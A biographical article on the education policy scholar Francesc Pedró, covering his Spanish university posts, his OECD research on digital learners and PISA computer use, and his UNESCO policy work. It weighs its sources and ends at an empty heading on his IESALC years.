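# Francesc Pedró: a career in Spanish universities, the OECD and UNESCO

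## Education and university posts in Spain, to 2005

Francesc Pedró (born in Barcelona in 1960) is a scholar of comparative education policy who has held a chair at Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona since September 1998. He taught at four Spanish universities before 2005. He worked in Paris for the OECD from 2005 and for UNESCO from 2010, and from May 2019 he directed IESALC, UNESCO's higher education institute in Caracas. According to his UPF staff notice, *Francesc Pedró*, he left IESALC in 2025 and returned to his chair.

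Comparative education is the study of how countries organise their schools and universities, and why similar policies have different results in different countries. Much of this work takes place outside universities, in international bodies that collect statistics from governments and advise them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, compares the policies of its members, which are mostly high-income states. Its education research unit is the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is also based in Paris. Its International Institute for Higher Education in Latin America and the Caribbean (IESALC) works on universities in that region.

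Most records of Pedró's early career are short notices from employers and conference organisers, probably based on information he supplied. The notices agree on the outline but differ on some titles and dates.

### Training and first posts

Pedró took his first degree in education at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, according to his UPF notice, the OECD's staff page from his years there, and RedCLARA's *Francesc Pedró*, a conference notice that the Latin American academic network published in 2021. But according to *Jo sóc UOC*, an anniversary magazine of the Open University of Catalonia by Delclós, Doñate and colleagues, he graduated in philosophy and letters from the University of Barcelona. The first version is likelier, although the OECD and RedCLARA texts share whole sentences and hardly count as independent sources.

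Pedró earned his doctorate at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university in Madrid, with a thesis on comparative education. None of the notices includes the thesis's title or year. In 1987, when he was in his mid-twenties, the Spanish education ministry published his book *Los precursores españoles de la educación comparada*. In the preface he thanks his colleagues in UNED's department of comparative education and history of education for taking over some of his duties while he did the research, so he was already on the staff. He also thanks José Luis García Garrido for ten years of teaching. If that figure is exact, they met at about the time Pedró started university. The book may have grown out of the thesis, but he does not call it a thesis.

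The book is about Spaniards who wrote on foreign schools in the nineteenth century. Histories of comparative education usually began with Marc-Antoine Jullien, a Frenchman who published a short plan for the field in 1817, and went on to German, British, French and American authors. They hardly mentioned Spaniards. Pedró wanted to show that Spain had its own tradition and had forgotten it. The first part of the book is an essay on who these writers were, how they got their knowledge and what they wanted it for. The second part is a catalogue of their works, which he meant as a tool for other researchers.

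He stopped at 1900 because in that year Michael Sadler gave the English lecture that laid the foundations of the discipline, a professor named Russell taught the first university course in it, and Spain created a ministry of public instruction. He chose his starting point by reasoning that nobody could be a precursor in the study of national education systems before such systems existed.

One of the earliest Spanish traces is an anonymous article of 16 January 1818 in the periodical *Crónica Científica y Literaria*, which the historian Julio Ruiz Berrio brought to light. Its author proposed a comparative table of Europe's main educational establishments, which a small commission would compile with the help of correspondents abroad. Ruiz Berrio was almost certain that the author had read Jullien's pamphlet, published only months earlier.

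Many of the people in Pedró's catalogue were teachers, civil servants or politicians, and most had liberal and progressive leanings. Some visited foreign schools while in exile, others on official commissions or out of professional interest. Pedró counted their journeys by five-year period and by country. Despite their travels, they were not independent observers, because they also relied heavily on French books about education. In the essay's last chapter, on method, he discusses how to study a foreign system, what comparison is for and how far statistics help, and he ends by asking whether these people had really been precursors.

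After his doctorate, Pedró did postdoctoral study at the Institute of Education in London. The OECD gives the subject as comparative education, while UPF and RedCLARA give it as comparative public policy. The UPF notice also lists teaching at Ramon Llull University, a private university in Barcelona, but gives no dates or subject.

In 1993 Pedró and the German comparatist Jürgen Schriewer edited the second volume of a handbook of comparative education, *Manual de educación comparada*. Pedró had written the first volume with Velloso de Santisteban, a colleague from UNED. García Garrido (2005), Pedró's former teacher, surveyed the field in Spain in *Diez años de educación comparada en España* and placed the 1993 volume among the period's fundamental contributions to the theory of the discipline.

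### The Open University of Catalonia

In the early 1990s UNED was the only Spanish university that offered degrees at a distance, and it taught in Spanish. The Catalan government wanted good distance education in Catalan and gave the task to Gabriel Ferraté, an engineer who had led the Polytechnic University of Catalonia for most of the previous two decades. This led to the Open University of Catalonia (UOC). Albert Sangrà, a founding member, told Maina (2021) in an interview in *Universitat Oberta de Catalunya* that about ten people started it, including the rector's team and the first few professors. They ran a pilot with 200 students and two short degrees, in business studies and psychopedagogy, the Spanish term for educational psychology and guidance.

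UOC was new in that the whole university ran over the internet from the first day. Its students, most of them adults who had missed university or dropped out, studied through what UOC called its Virtual Campus at whatever hour suited them. In Sangrà's view, traditional distance education rested on giving people access to content. UOC also intended students to have regular contact with teachers and fellow students, and to learn by doing set tasks and getting comments on them.

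UOC also divided the professor's job in two. A full-time professor is responsible for a course's content and assessment criteria. Part-time instructors, who usually teach at other universities or work in the relevant profession, each spend a semester setting activities, answering students' questions and marking their work. When enrolment rises, the university can hire more instructors without rebuilding the course. Sangrà, who helped found UOC, maintains that student numbers can change in this way without harming quality, but he gives no figures to support this.

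Pedró's part in this is well documented, but sources disagree on the dates. His UPF page lists him as "vice-chancellor" from UOC's founding in 1994 until 1998. According to Delclós and colleagues, he was UOC's first vice-rector for educational innovation and research, in the academic years 1996–97 and 1997–98. The titles differ mainly because of translation. A rector heads a Spanish university, and Ferraté held that office at UOC from 1995 to 2005, as UOC's biography of him, *Dr. Gabriel Ferraté i Pascual*, confirms. In Britain the vice-chancellor is the head, so the OECD's "pro-vice-chancellor" is a better English title for Pedró, who was one of the rector's deputies.

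The magazine's dates are more precise and come from UOC itself, so he was probably vice-rector for only the last two of the four years. He may still have worked on the project from the start. Imma Tubella, the rector in 2010, said so in her foreword to the printed text of his UOC lecture, *Entre el conservadorisme i el messianisme* (2010), where she called him one of the thinkers behind the university's teaching model and credited him with much of its early success. Some of this praise is courtesy to a guest of honour, but she had little reason to invent the connection.

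The post covered research and new teaching methods and, according to RedCLARA, international relations as well. On his teaching page at Pompeu Fabra University, Pedró says he designed online learning environments, developed multimedia course modules, and tried out ways of teaching that suited the medium.

### Pompeu Fabra University

In September 1998 Pedró took up a chair in educational policy in UPF's Department of Political and Social Sciences. García Garrido remarks in his survey that it was odd for UPF to have a chair of comparative education policy when it had no degrees in education. Elsewhere in Spain the subject mostly belonged to education faculties, where historians often taught it as a sideline. Pedró taught it among political scientists, and in his books of these years he treated schooling and universities as fields of public policy like any other.

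He also held a management post at the university, and sources again differ on his title. His current UPF page lists him as vice-rector for teaching quality until 2005. The OECD and RedCLARA call him academic director of the university's programme for educational quality, and according to the author's note in his 2004 book, *Fauna académica*, he was directing that programme at the time. "Director" is the safer title because the note is the only one of these sources written while he held the post. He also coordinated Catalonia's university entrance examinations, according to the same note, though RedCLARA later wrote that he "chaired" the system.

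Pedró received the Vicens Vives Award for Teaching Quality, a Catalan prize for university teachers, in 1998. On his teaching page he links it to his classroom work at UPF, but his chair there began only in September of that year. Either he had taught there before, or the prize was partly for work done elsewhere.

*Fauna académica* compares the academic profession in the fifteen countries then in the European Union. The Catalan government's department for universities requested the study in 2001, and Spain's education ministry added a grant the following year. The title comes from a joke an English professor told Pedró. In it, a professor is shut alone in a night train compartment with good books and enough to drink, and by morning the guard finds that the professor has acquired an assistant and the compartment has become a department. Some seventeen years later, a German professor told him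 the same joke with a different drink. Pedró concluded that academics across Europe belong to one species, with shared values and troubles, though it is dividing into more and more varieties. He thinks they are closer to the teachers of medieval Bologna and Paris than to members of other professions today.

Governments wanted more from universities, in both teaching and research, while giving them less money or tying it to results. Since the 1980s, reformers had come to see some of the profession's most characteristic features as obstacles to change. Pedró asks how professors had adapted and whether some systems had coped better than others. The German model, which goes back to Wilhelm von Humboldt and unites teaching with research, might have fared differently from the French, or Napoleonic, model, which tends to separate them. He also asks what the profession looks like in each country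 (who controls appointments, how people get in, what they earn), where fifteen years of reform were leading, and which reforms might work in Spain.

Pedró doesn't count part-timers whose main job is outside the university, and he sorts everyone else into three grades with Spanish names. The same title can mean different things in different countries. An "associate professor" could be a full professor on a temporary contract in France, a full professor's assistant in Belgium, an outside professional who teaches a few classes in Spain, or someone at the lowest level of the academic career in Italy.

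Pedró argues for comparing policies, whereas most authors compared structures. He cites examples such as England and Sweden, which both had comprehensive secondary schools, taking all children without selection. Their systems looked alike on paper, but their governments ran them so differently that social mobility and pupils' attainment differed widely. Comparing countries that try much the same policy is also close to running an experiment, since the policy stays roughly constant while the surroundings change. For Pedró, a useful result would be a well-founded warning that a measure which served one country well will probably fail in another, given how the second country works. He does not expect such comparisons to produce laws of the form "if A, then B".

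Pedró had less evidence than his plan called for. He worked from existing studies, from databases such as that of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and from questionnaires filled in by specialists in each country. He admits that these specialists were part of the systems he was asking them to judge from outside. Many of the statistical series had gaps, and fifteen countries are too few for elaborate calculations. He had also criticized earlier books about the profession, most of which he considered to be national chapters with an introduction and a conclusion attached. His own informants were much like the people who wrote those chapters, but he did all the comparing himself.

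On this point Pedró returned to Agustín Sardá, the Catalan lawyer and teacher trainer who was the subject of his 1987 book. Sardá had written in 1892 that he could have learned the theory of French schooling in his study in a few days, and that Spain kept passing disappointing laws because its legislators copied things they had read about in France but never seen. Pedró quotes him at length and concedes that he could not meet the standard of first-hand observation himself, since no one could spend long enough in every country of the European Union.

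Pedró found the comparative studies that intergovernmental organisations commission mostly descriptive and weak on explanation, but valuable for the data they assembled and the international trends that others could then find in them. One of his examples was a 1991 OECD report on higher education outside universities. In 2005 he left Barcelona to work for the OECD.

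## Research on technology and learning at the OECD, 2005 to 2010

Pedró was a senior policy analyst at CERI, where he worked mostly on how digital technology affects young people's learning, a subject he already knew from designing online courses at UOC. In 2008 Ángel Gurría, the OECD's secretary-general, compared the organisation's education work to a stool whose three legs were comparative statistics, policy advice, and CERI's role of examining longer-term questions and promoting research and innovation. His remark appears in the OECD's *CERI's 40th Anniversary Conference on "Learning in the 21st Century"* (2008), a paper for CERI's governing board.

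CERI analysts wrote background papers, sent questionnaires to governments, visited countries with outside experts and managed the resulting reports. The OECD published these reports under its own name, so it is often hard to tell which arguments were Pedró's. His signed papers and talks are a better guide to his views and are more cautious than some of the official texts.

According to the OECD's staff notice, Pedró ran New Millennium Learners, the project on how digital technology affects school-age learners, and was in charge of the reviews of educational research and development in member countries. He also had a new project on "systemic innovation", with strands on vocational training and digital learning resources. One biographical notice says his OECD work lasted until 2011, but he joined UNESCO in 2010. He was still appearing as an OECD analyst that September, so he probably moved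 in the last months of the year.

### New Millennium Learners

In *The New Millennium Learners*, Pedró (2006) asked whether people who had grown up with digital media were a new kind of learner, whether they existed in every OECD country, and what schools should do about them. The project began the following year. According to the OECD's *New Millennium Learners*, a summary of a later project paper, the plan was to study these learners until the end of 2008 and then look at how schools were responding.

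The label adapts one from the American writers Neil Howe and William Strauss, whose book *Millennials Rising* (2000) described people born from the 1980s onwards as quite unlike Generation X before them. Other writers gave much the same people different names, such as the Net Generation and *homo zappiens*. Marc Prensky called them "digital natives" and their teachers "digital immigrants", who had learned the digital language late and spoke it with an accent. Pedró wrote about the same generation but focused on learning. He was most interested in the contradiction that pupils might notice between how they used computers at home and how they used them in class.

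For the 2006 paper, he compared countries using existing data from the 2003 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which also includes questions about pupils' lives. On average, half of the pupils used a computer nearly every day at home, but only 8% did so at school. Across countries, the home figure ranged from 25% to 70% and the school figure from 1% to 25%. Countries where pupils used computers a lot at home were not especially likely to have heavy use at school.

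The paper has at least one mistake. Pedró writes that 20% to 90% of pupils, depending on the country, had used a computer for five years or more, and that 15% to 55% had an internet connection at home. These figures fit the axes of his own chart only if the two ranges are swapped.

Within countries, the generation looked less uniform than its name suggested. Boys had been using computers for longer and mostly played games on them, while girls preferred e-mail and chat. In a French survey by Dominique Pasquier, 8% of high school pupils from better-off families often chatted by instant message, against 27% of those from poorer families. Pedró had thought it reasonable to expect richer children to use technology more. The finding covered only one activity in one country, but it made him doubt that income alone explained who used which technologies.

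Pedró was less careful about how technology changes the mind. He wrote of the generation's "inevitably short attention spans" and thought that traditional school systems no longer suited today's pupils, but admitted in the same paper that researchers had hardly tested the effects of technology on cognitive development. He also found no empirical support for the popular belief that this generation was more hopeful, more determined and closer to its parents. He reprinted part of a British schoolgirl's essay in text-message spelling, which begins "My smmr hols wr CWOT" ("My summer holidays were a complete waste of time"). He warned teachers against rejecting such writing too quickly, since businesses were using it too.

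Governments had bought computers, trained teachers and paid for digital materials, but the promised improvements had mostly not appeared. Pedró advised them to begin with the pupils, by asking what they expected from technology at school, narrowing the gap between home and classroom, and encouraging educational software that borrowed what made video games attractive.

By 2008 the project had produced firmer conclusions about the research. The OECD's conference paper reports solid evidence that using digital media affects visual-spatial skills and non-verbal intelligence. Researchers had no such evidence for critical thinking, creativity and the ability to reflect on one's own learning, the benefits people most hoped for. They had enough evidence to conclude that video games with violence or sexual stereotypes harm young people, particularly those who play a lot.

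The evidence on school achievement was inconclusive, partly because a computer is only a tool, which good and bad teachers can use for suitable and unsuitable tasks. Nobody had also run the large studies, following the same pupils over several years, that could have settled the matter.

Pedró made the same complaint in slides about the project, also titled *The New Millennium Learners* like the paper. He added that studies did not build on one another, concentrated on the harms and seldom reached teachers or parents. He also showed results from an Ipsos MORI poll of 2,417 pupils. When asked for the three things they did most often in class, 52% included copying from the board or a book. More pupils chose groups (55%) than any other way to learn, including using computers.

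Pedró wrote a chapter in 2009 about New Millennium Learners in higher education, and Bates, a specialist in online learning, quotes its conclusions. Pedró thought it misleading to suppose that all students fitted this image, because they used technology in different ways and clear divides remained. He found too little evidence to conclude that technology was changing how they learned, what they valued or what they expected of teaching. Most students wanted technology to make academic work more convenient and productive, not to transform teaching.

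In September 2010 he took this argument back to UOC in a lecture titled *Between Conservatism and Messianism*. According to Ismael Peña-López's notes, Pedró called the term "digital native" too generic to be useful. He said students in general put face-to-face contact first and did not want to be part of experiments that might not help them learn, so innovation in education should be risk-free. A reader of the notes replied that no innovation can be risk-free, which seems a fair objection, particularly since Pedró himself was asking for large-scale experiments.

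The project also looked at what governments were doing about "21st-century skills", such as handling information and communicating. An OECD working paper used questionnaire answers from 17 countries or regions. Most of the 17 mentioned these skills in their regulations or guidelines for compulsory schooling, but few had defined them and almost none had a clear policy for assessing them.

### Computer use and PISA scores

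The project's main statistical study, *Are the New Millennium Learners Making the Grade?*, came out in April 2010. Its author is the OECD, but its entry in a library catalogue includes the line "Report managed by Francesc Pedro". Pedró announced the study in an e-mail that forster forwarded to a mailing list (*OECD releases a new report*, 2010). CERI produced the study with the OECD's science and technology directorate and with support from the Norwegian education ministry.

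The OECD (2006) had already reported in January 2006, using PISA 2003 data, that established computer users tended to do better in key school subjects than pupils with little experience or confidence. The new study used data from PISA 2006, in which science was the main subject. More than 400,000 students in 57 countries took part in that round, according to the OECD's *PISA 2006* (2007), but the questionnaire about computers was optional, and only some of those countries used it.

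Pupils reported how often they used a computer, on a scale from almost every day to never. The study could then compare the scores of frequent and infrequent users, separately for home and school. It had much less information about what teachers did with the computers.

The World Bank's *Technology Use and Educational Performance in PISA*, a blog post by Michael Trucano, quotes the central finding that pupils who used computers more at home performed better, even after the analysts allowed for socio-economic status. They found no significant correlation for use at school. Some analysts explained the school result by arguing that teaching matters and hours at the keyboard do not. If so, it is hard to see why the hours should matter at home, where pupils mostly used computers for entertainment.

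The study's other main idea was a "second digital divide". The first divide is between people who have computers and those who do not. The OECD's *Are the New Millennium Learners Making the Grade?* places the second between pupils who have the skills to benefit from a computer and those who lack them, and it links those skills closely to a family's money, culture and social connections. In his slides, Pedró called this a Matthew effect, after the gospel verse in which those who have are given more. He also presented figures there showing that young people whose parents used the internet daily had 27% higher odds of using it for educational purposes than those whose parents hardly ever did.

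These findings do not show that home computers raise science scores. Allowing for socio-economic status makes the pupils being compared similar only in the parts of their background that the questionnaire captures. Parents who help with homework may also encourage their children to use a computer. Good pupils may also use computers more because they find more to do with them. PISA tests each pupil once, so the data cannot show whether anyone improved after getting a computer. The school result is open to doubt for similar reasons. If teachers gave weaker pupils more computer time to help them catch up, a real benefit could fail to show up in the averages.

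eSchool News' *Study questions digital-divide efforts* (2010) set the OECD's result beside work by two researchers, Vigdor and Ladd. When they compared different students with one another, they too found that those with a computer at home did better. Yet the news outlet presented their study as a warning about home computers, and concluded that programmes to close the digital divide should also educate parents.

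The OECD's advice went beyond what its data supported. The OECD wanted governments to tell the public that computer use matters for young people's education, and to get teachers to use computers often enough to make a difference. It argued that clear correlations with performance would appear only then. This assumes a benefit that the study had not found in schools. The call for experimental research on computer use at school, also recommended in the World Bank's summary, has better support and is closer to what Pedró was saying in his talks.

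In his e-mail Pedró wrote that work had started on a new edition with PISA 2009 data. The project's final report, however, was *Connected Minds*, which the OECD published in 2012, after he had left. *Connected Minds* examines whether evidence supports the claim that today's students are "digital natives", what research shows about effects on cognition, values and expectations, and what follows for policy. These are nearly the same questions as in his 2009 chapter. According to *Connected Minds report*, a short notice from the MacArthur Foundation, one of the book's funders, the book mainly argues that education needs to accommodate the variety of students' preferences and habits, which is far from the idea of a single generation with a single way of learning.

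### Systemic innovation

Pedró's other large project was about how education systems change. The OECD's *Working Out Change* (2009) defines systemic innovation as any dynamic, system-wide change intended to add value to education. The definition depends on intention, so a reform that fails still counts. The book draws on 14 cases in vocational training from Australia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Mexico and Switzerland. According to the OECD's project page, each country proposed two or three of its recent reforms, and teams of experts then visited to find out who had started each reform, what knowledge its designers had used and how the results would be judged.

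Pedró was on the team for Switzerland, where about two-thirds of young people enter work through vocational training. He visited for three days in April 2008 with two CERI colleagues and a business representative. The OECD's *Systemic Innovation in the Swiss VET System* (2008) describes how the country reformed its basic commercial training, a three-year apprenticeship that some 30,000 young people enter each year to train for office and trade jobs.

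Companies had asked for the change because they found the teaching too academic and too remote from the work. The federal office for vocational training set up a task force in 1996, and in 1998 about 150 apprentices began a pilot version. Another 750 apprentices in 400 companies joined a year later. Researchers from Germany and Geneva surveyed the pilot groups and a control group, and the organisers adjusted the programme before it went nationwide in 2003. Apprentices now spent two days a week at school for the first two years and one day in the third, when they were most useful to their employers.

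Even after this preparation, the national launch had problems, mainly because some schools and companies expected too much. A second task force proposed corrections, which took effect in 2006. A cost-benefit study by the University of Bern found that the reform had made the first two years more expensive for companies, but projected that the third year would more than make up for this.

The visitors were more critical of a second Swiss scheme, which assigned a case manager to pupils at risk of dropping out before they reached vocational training. A commissioned study had estimated that 2.5% to 3% of those leaving compulsory school had difficulty with this step, but the designers had otherwise relied largely on what practitioners already knew. The visitors found no sign that the cantons had used international research in their plans. They also asked why help should start so late in a child's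 schooling, when studies of child development might have suggested a better age.

The Swiss report calls for some caution because the federal office that ran the training system also commissioned the study and suggested the cases. In addition, the case-management scheme had not yet begun operating, and the visitors did not meet the teachers and social workers who would have to make it work. *Working Out Change* is rightly cautious about generalising from such material. It sorts reforms by process, output and context, but the OECD presents the resulting types as hypotheses for others to test.

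The Swiss report also cites a 2007 review from the series on educational research that Pedró ran. The reviewers found that Switzerland had no real national strategy for educational research and development except in vocational training, where the federal office had the authority and a budget.

*Inspired by Technology, Driven by Pedagogy* (2010) combined his two subjects, technology and learning. On his research page at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Pedró cites it for the view that technology can transform university teaching when its use is based on sound educational principles, though the book's subtitle, *A Systemic Approach to Technology-Based School Innovations*, suggests that it is mainly about schools.

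### TALIS and Giving Knowledge for Free

Pedró has claimed a leading part in two more OECD projects, but there is little evidence for either claim. He has said that he was responsible for TALIS, the OECD's survey of teachers and school heads. The OECD's notice of his duties does not mention the survey, although the first round was under way during his years there. He also leaves it out on Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Management* page, where he names the large OECD projects he led. He may have contributed to the survey, but the evidence does not establish that he led it.

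He does name *Giving Knowledge for Free* (2007) on that page. It was CERI's study of open educational resources, digital teaching materials that anyone may use and adapt without paying. The staff notice omits this project too, but that proves less, because the book may already have been finished when the notice was written. His own statement is still the only evidence that he led the project.

The study examined why universities gave away some of their materials even though they were competing harder than ever. CERI's answer was that giving materials away could itself be a way to compete. It also expected more argument about companies that built businesses on free materials. The OECD's conference paper includes survey results from Jan Hylén, a Swedish researcher, in which 4% of students used open educational resources and 78% did not know they existed.

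## Education policy adviser at UNESCO in Paris, 2010 to 2019

Pedró advised a much more varied group of governments at UNESCO than he had at the OECD. UNESCO has more than 190 member states, rich and poor, and none of them has to follow its advice.

UNESCO's *Activating Policy Levers for Education 2030* (2018), which he directed, gives his title as Chief of the Section of Education Policy. The section belonged to the Division for Policies and Lifelong Learning Systems. In a 2016 press release, the government of St Kitts and Nevis called him "Chief of Development and Education Policies", which may be an earlier title or a mistake.

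According to Pompeu Fabra University, Pedró led UNESCO's policy advice from 2010. *Dr. Francesc Pedro*, an undated profile from WISE, an education summit in Qatar, matches this account and lists *Connected Minds* as forthcoming. That book came out in 2012, so he was probably in charge by then. According to the World Bank's *Gwang-Chol Chang*, Chang became chief of the section in June 2019, a month after Pedró took over at IESALC.

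In an account for Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Pedró says he managed analysts, statisticians and consultants who served more than thirty member states. They reviewed national policies, compared policies across countries and monitored the right to education. According to WISE, the work also covered policy on technology in schools.

Monitoring the right to education is partly legal work. UNESCO's 1960 Convention against Discrimination in Education binds the states that ratify it and allows no reservations. UNESCO also holds periodic consultations in which it asks governments for reports. In a submission on St Kitts and Nevis, UNESCO (2026) notes that the country had not ratified the convention but had sent a report for the tenth consultation. UNESCO's *Right to education law and policy review guidelines* (2014) is a 51-page booklet for governments that want to check their laws and policies against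 international standards.

Around 2016, Pedró also coordinated and finalised guidelines on education policy and planning for UNESCO. Colleagues in Kingston and Islamabad wrote the parts on projections, costing and monitoring.

### The review of St Kitts and Nevis

UNESCO reviewed a country's education laws and policies when its government asked, according to RedCLARA. The reviews aimed to bring these into line with SDG 4, the United Nations goal of inclusive, good-quality education for all by 2030. One review from Pedró's years in Paris covered St Kitts and Nevis, a federation of two Caribbean islands with about 50,000 people. His list of books includes *Guidelines for Education Policy Reviews*, published in 2020, just after he left Paris.

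In 2014 the country's education ministry decided it needed a five-year plan. ZIZ News' *Education Policy Review Publication and Press Conference* reports that UNESCO commissioned the review. But according to SKNIS's *First Education Policy Review Conducted in Latin America and the Caribbean Unveiled* (2016), a release from the government's information service, UNESCO received the commission. The government's version is more likely, since the ministry already wanted a plan and UNESCO worked on request.

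A team from UNESCO's headquarters met the deputy premier of Nevis on 18 November 2014 to discuss an education policy review and a strategy document (Nevis Island Administration, *UNESCO assisting SKN with formation of Education Sector Policy Review*, 2014). UNESCO and the government agreed to cover teachers, the curriculum, conditions in primary and lower secondary schools, and how the ministry planned, funded and monitored the system.

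Pedró and Megumi Watanabe, a programme specialist in his section, worked with a national team under Neva Pemberton, the education planner in Nevis. In October 2015 UNESCO's experts went through the report with the ministry in St Kitts. Pemberton travelled to Paris the following January to discuss next steps, according to SKNIS's *UNESCO assistance facilitates enhanced education policy in St. Kitts and Nevis* (2016). There, Pedró promised further help. He said the country needed better information and people who could turn it into evidence for policy. The government presented the final report to the public on 20 September 2016.

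The OECD has a more formal procedure for its own reviews. The country first writes a background report. An outside team then visits for two weeks and writes the review, and the minister answers questions from other countries' delegates at a session of the OECD's Education Committee. In St Kitts and Nevis, UNESCO discussed the findings with the ministry that had to act on them. David Doyle, the country's ambassador to UNESCO, called the review "independent and penetrating". "Independent" is too strong, because the government had helped choose the topics, supplied part of the team and approved the findings before publication. But a ministry that has worked on a report is probably more willing to use it.

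The main recommendation on teachers was to set up a Teaching Service Commission, SKNVibes quoted the education minister, Shawn Richards, as saying. The reviewers also wanted the ministry to change how it recruited teachers, because many young people had gone almost straight from their studies into the classroom. They identified eight policy issues about teachers alone, including quality assurance and accountability.

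According to Richards, by September 2016 the ministry had ordered openSIS (a web-based system for student records), paid for its officers to train in planning, and appointed a chief of education planning. He did not list the new commission. He said the ministry was also using the recommendations to draft the five-year plan, which it expected to start in 2017.

Progress on teaching seems to have been slower. At UNESCO's General Conference in November 2019, Richards spoke of priorities arising from "this review", probably the one UNESCO had finished four years earlier. According to SKNIS, the country was still building a framework for professionalising teachers, and Richards called the national curriculum and assessment framework outdated. Doyle was more positive, and in WIC News' *St Kitts-Nevis leads way in UNESCO amongst all Caribbean states* he credits the review with helping the government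 concentrate on the curriculum and teachers. Both men represented the government that had asked for the review, so neither is a neutral judge of its effects.

### Governance, school leadership and monitoring

Pemberton had complained in Paris of an "implementation gap" between making policy and acting on it. The foreword to *Activating Policy Levers for Education 2030* repeats the phrase and the complaint that ministries have plenty of ideas about education but often fail to carry them out. The contributors recommend three "levers" that they think governments use badly: governance, school leadership, and monitoring and evaluation.

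Pedró designed the project and directed the report, but other people did most of the writing. Regional specialists produced reviews and national case studies in 2014 and 2015, and UNESCO staff compared them. Watanabe led the work on governance, Hilaire Mputu on school leadership, and Nyi Nyi Thaung and Keith Holmes on monitoring. In *Fauna académica*, Pedró had criticised books that simply collected national chapters. For this project, his section gave all the specialists the same framework and research questions, which should have made their answers easier to compare.

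UNESCO's contributors define governance as the way a country makes, carries out and evaluates policy when the government is only one of many parties involved, including private schools, tutoring companies, foreign donors, teachers and parents. For decades, discussion of the subject in developing countries had amounted to a call for decentralisation. The contributors thought that central government still had to set the direction, coordinate everyone else and probably regulate them too. They admit that poorer countries are short of officials who can do this.

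They also expect dialogue to produce consensus, and consensus to produce policies that the country regards as its own and keeps for longer. This is plausible where the parties want similar things. But consultation can also let a well-organised group block a reform, a possibility the introduction does not discuss.

The second lever is the headteacher, who in many countries is still an administrator with no say over the curriculum or policy on teachers. The volume cites research in which school leadership comes second only to classroom teaching as an influence on pupils' learning. Its contributors want heads to become "instructional leaders", who share decisions with teachers and help them teach better.

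Heads need certain conditions for this, including clear responsibilities, training, feedback on their work, suitable regulations and decent pay. Countries that benefited from better school leadership had generally created such conditions first, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the heads.

The contributors repeat that no single model suits every country, but they also maintain that successful heads everywhere draw on the same skills and that governments should not use cultural differences as an excuse for delay. In 2004 Pedró had worried more about copying a measure from a country where it worked to one where it would fail.

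The problem with monitoring is mostly too much unconnected data. Almost every country has basic education statistics, and more and more countries test pupils. But records of teachers' pay, school inspections and pupils' results are often kept in separate systems, and statistical offices produce more tables than they can interpret. The contributors want officials to decide first what they need to know and why. They also want rules on privacy, protection from political interference, and a balance between holding schools to account and helping them improve. They do not think evidence can settle policy by itself, because people with different values interpret it differently.

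The introduction describes the three levers as an "untapped massive potential" for reaching SDG 4, though it adds that they work only through policies closer to learning, such as those on teachers and the curriculum. It does not support the word "massive" with any estimate of how much pupils would gain.

### Technology and teaching

Pedró kept writing about technology while he was at UNESCO. In *Tecnologías para la transformación de la educación* (2017), a book for the Fundación Santillana in Spain, he looked for ways of using technology that had improved learning in compulsory schooling, mainly in Latin America. In 2016 he had presented a draft at five seminars in Bogotá, São Paulo, Lima, Madrid and Santiago, with more than a thousand participants in all. Parts of the text are older, since almost the same statement of aims appears in a document from the Fundación Santillana (2015).

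Pedró thinks people should ask what happens when a teacher designs lessons that could not work without computers, rather than how computers affect results. Teachers use computers in too many different ways for one answer to the second question to make sense.

He has good evidence that equipment alone achieves little. In an experiment with more than 9,400 students in 132 schools, scores did not differ significantly between those who used maths and reading programs and those who did not. In PISA 2012, pupils who used computers moderately at school did slightly better than those who rarely used them, but very frequent use brought no reliable advantage. The countries that had invested most in technology did not get better results either. His earlier OECD study had also found no significant link between computer use at school and PISA scores.

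In a large American study, maths software that made pupils reason about problems raised their achievement, but software that made repetitive practice more entertaining seemed to lower it, perhaps because it distracted them.

Pedró borrows a distinction between first-order and second-order changes from Larry Cuban, an American historian of education. A first-order change improves what a class already does. When pencil and paper replaced pupils' slates, notes lasted longer, but teaching stayed much the same. A second-order change makes new kinds of lesson possible. Once each pupil had a textbook, a teacher could ask the whole class to read a passage silently or underline unknown words. Pedró's test of a real transformation is whether teachers would have to redesign their lessons if the tool disappeared, as they would without textbooks. In his view most classroom technology fails this test,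 so schools are paying more to do what they did before.

Some of his success stories are less convincing than this argument. In one, struggling ninth-grade students of English each got a laptop with internet access and built websites about subjects such as the Holocaust, while a stronger group had traditional lessons. The students with laptops became very motivated, and their teacher and the researcher credited the technology. But these students also did a new kind of project, chose what to research and had help from a technology specialist. Pedró says elsewhere in the book that successful uses of technology usually come with other reforms, and that nobody can credit the technology alone for the gains.

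He also cites figures according to which using a device for half an hour a week raises "learning productivity" by less than 2%, while well-planned daily use raises it by 51% to 63%. He does not explain what "learning productivity" means. Such a large gain is hard to reconcile with the PISA results he reports shortly before.

Pedró names seven things that schools need if technology is to change teaching:

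- active and cooperative learning
- more individual teaching
- a curriculum built around what pupils can do with their knowledge
- tests that match that curriculum
- a plan for the whole system
- strong leadership
- support for teachers

To support teachers, Pedró recommends sending an experienced teacher into a colleague's classroom to work out together what needs to change, instead of taking the colleague away for a theoretical course. He gives the example of Paraguay Educa, which gave each child a computer and sent trainers to help teachers in class. According to Pedró, teachers there used the computers more than teachers in similar programmes in Peru and Uruguay, which lacked this kind of support.

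He still favours providing a device for every pupil, partly because most studies that found benefits looked at schools that did this. This is a poor reason on its own, because 40% of such schools in the United States reported that their students did not use the technology every day.

### The 2019 paper on artificial intelligence

The book also describes an old caricature of educational technology, in which a computer replaces the teacher and drills pupils until they can move on to the next unit. Pedró found that replacing teachers with devices had brought no significant gains. Two years later, he and his colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Pedró, Subosa and colleagues, 2019), a UNESCO paper on the technology's challenges and opportunities for sustainable development.

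Pedró, Miguel Subosa, Axel Rivas and Paula Valverde are the paper's main authors. Another twenty people contributed, including specialists from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, and UNESCO staff such as Keith Holmes, who had finalised the volume on policy levers. The paper was written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at a time when few schools had to deal with software that could write a pupil's essay.

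## Director of UNESCO's higher education institute in Caracas, 2019 to 2025, and return to Barcelona

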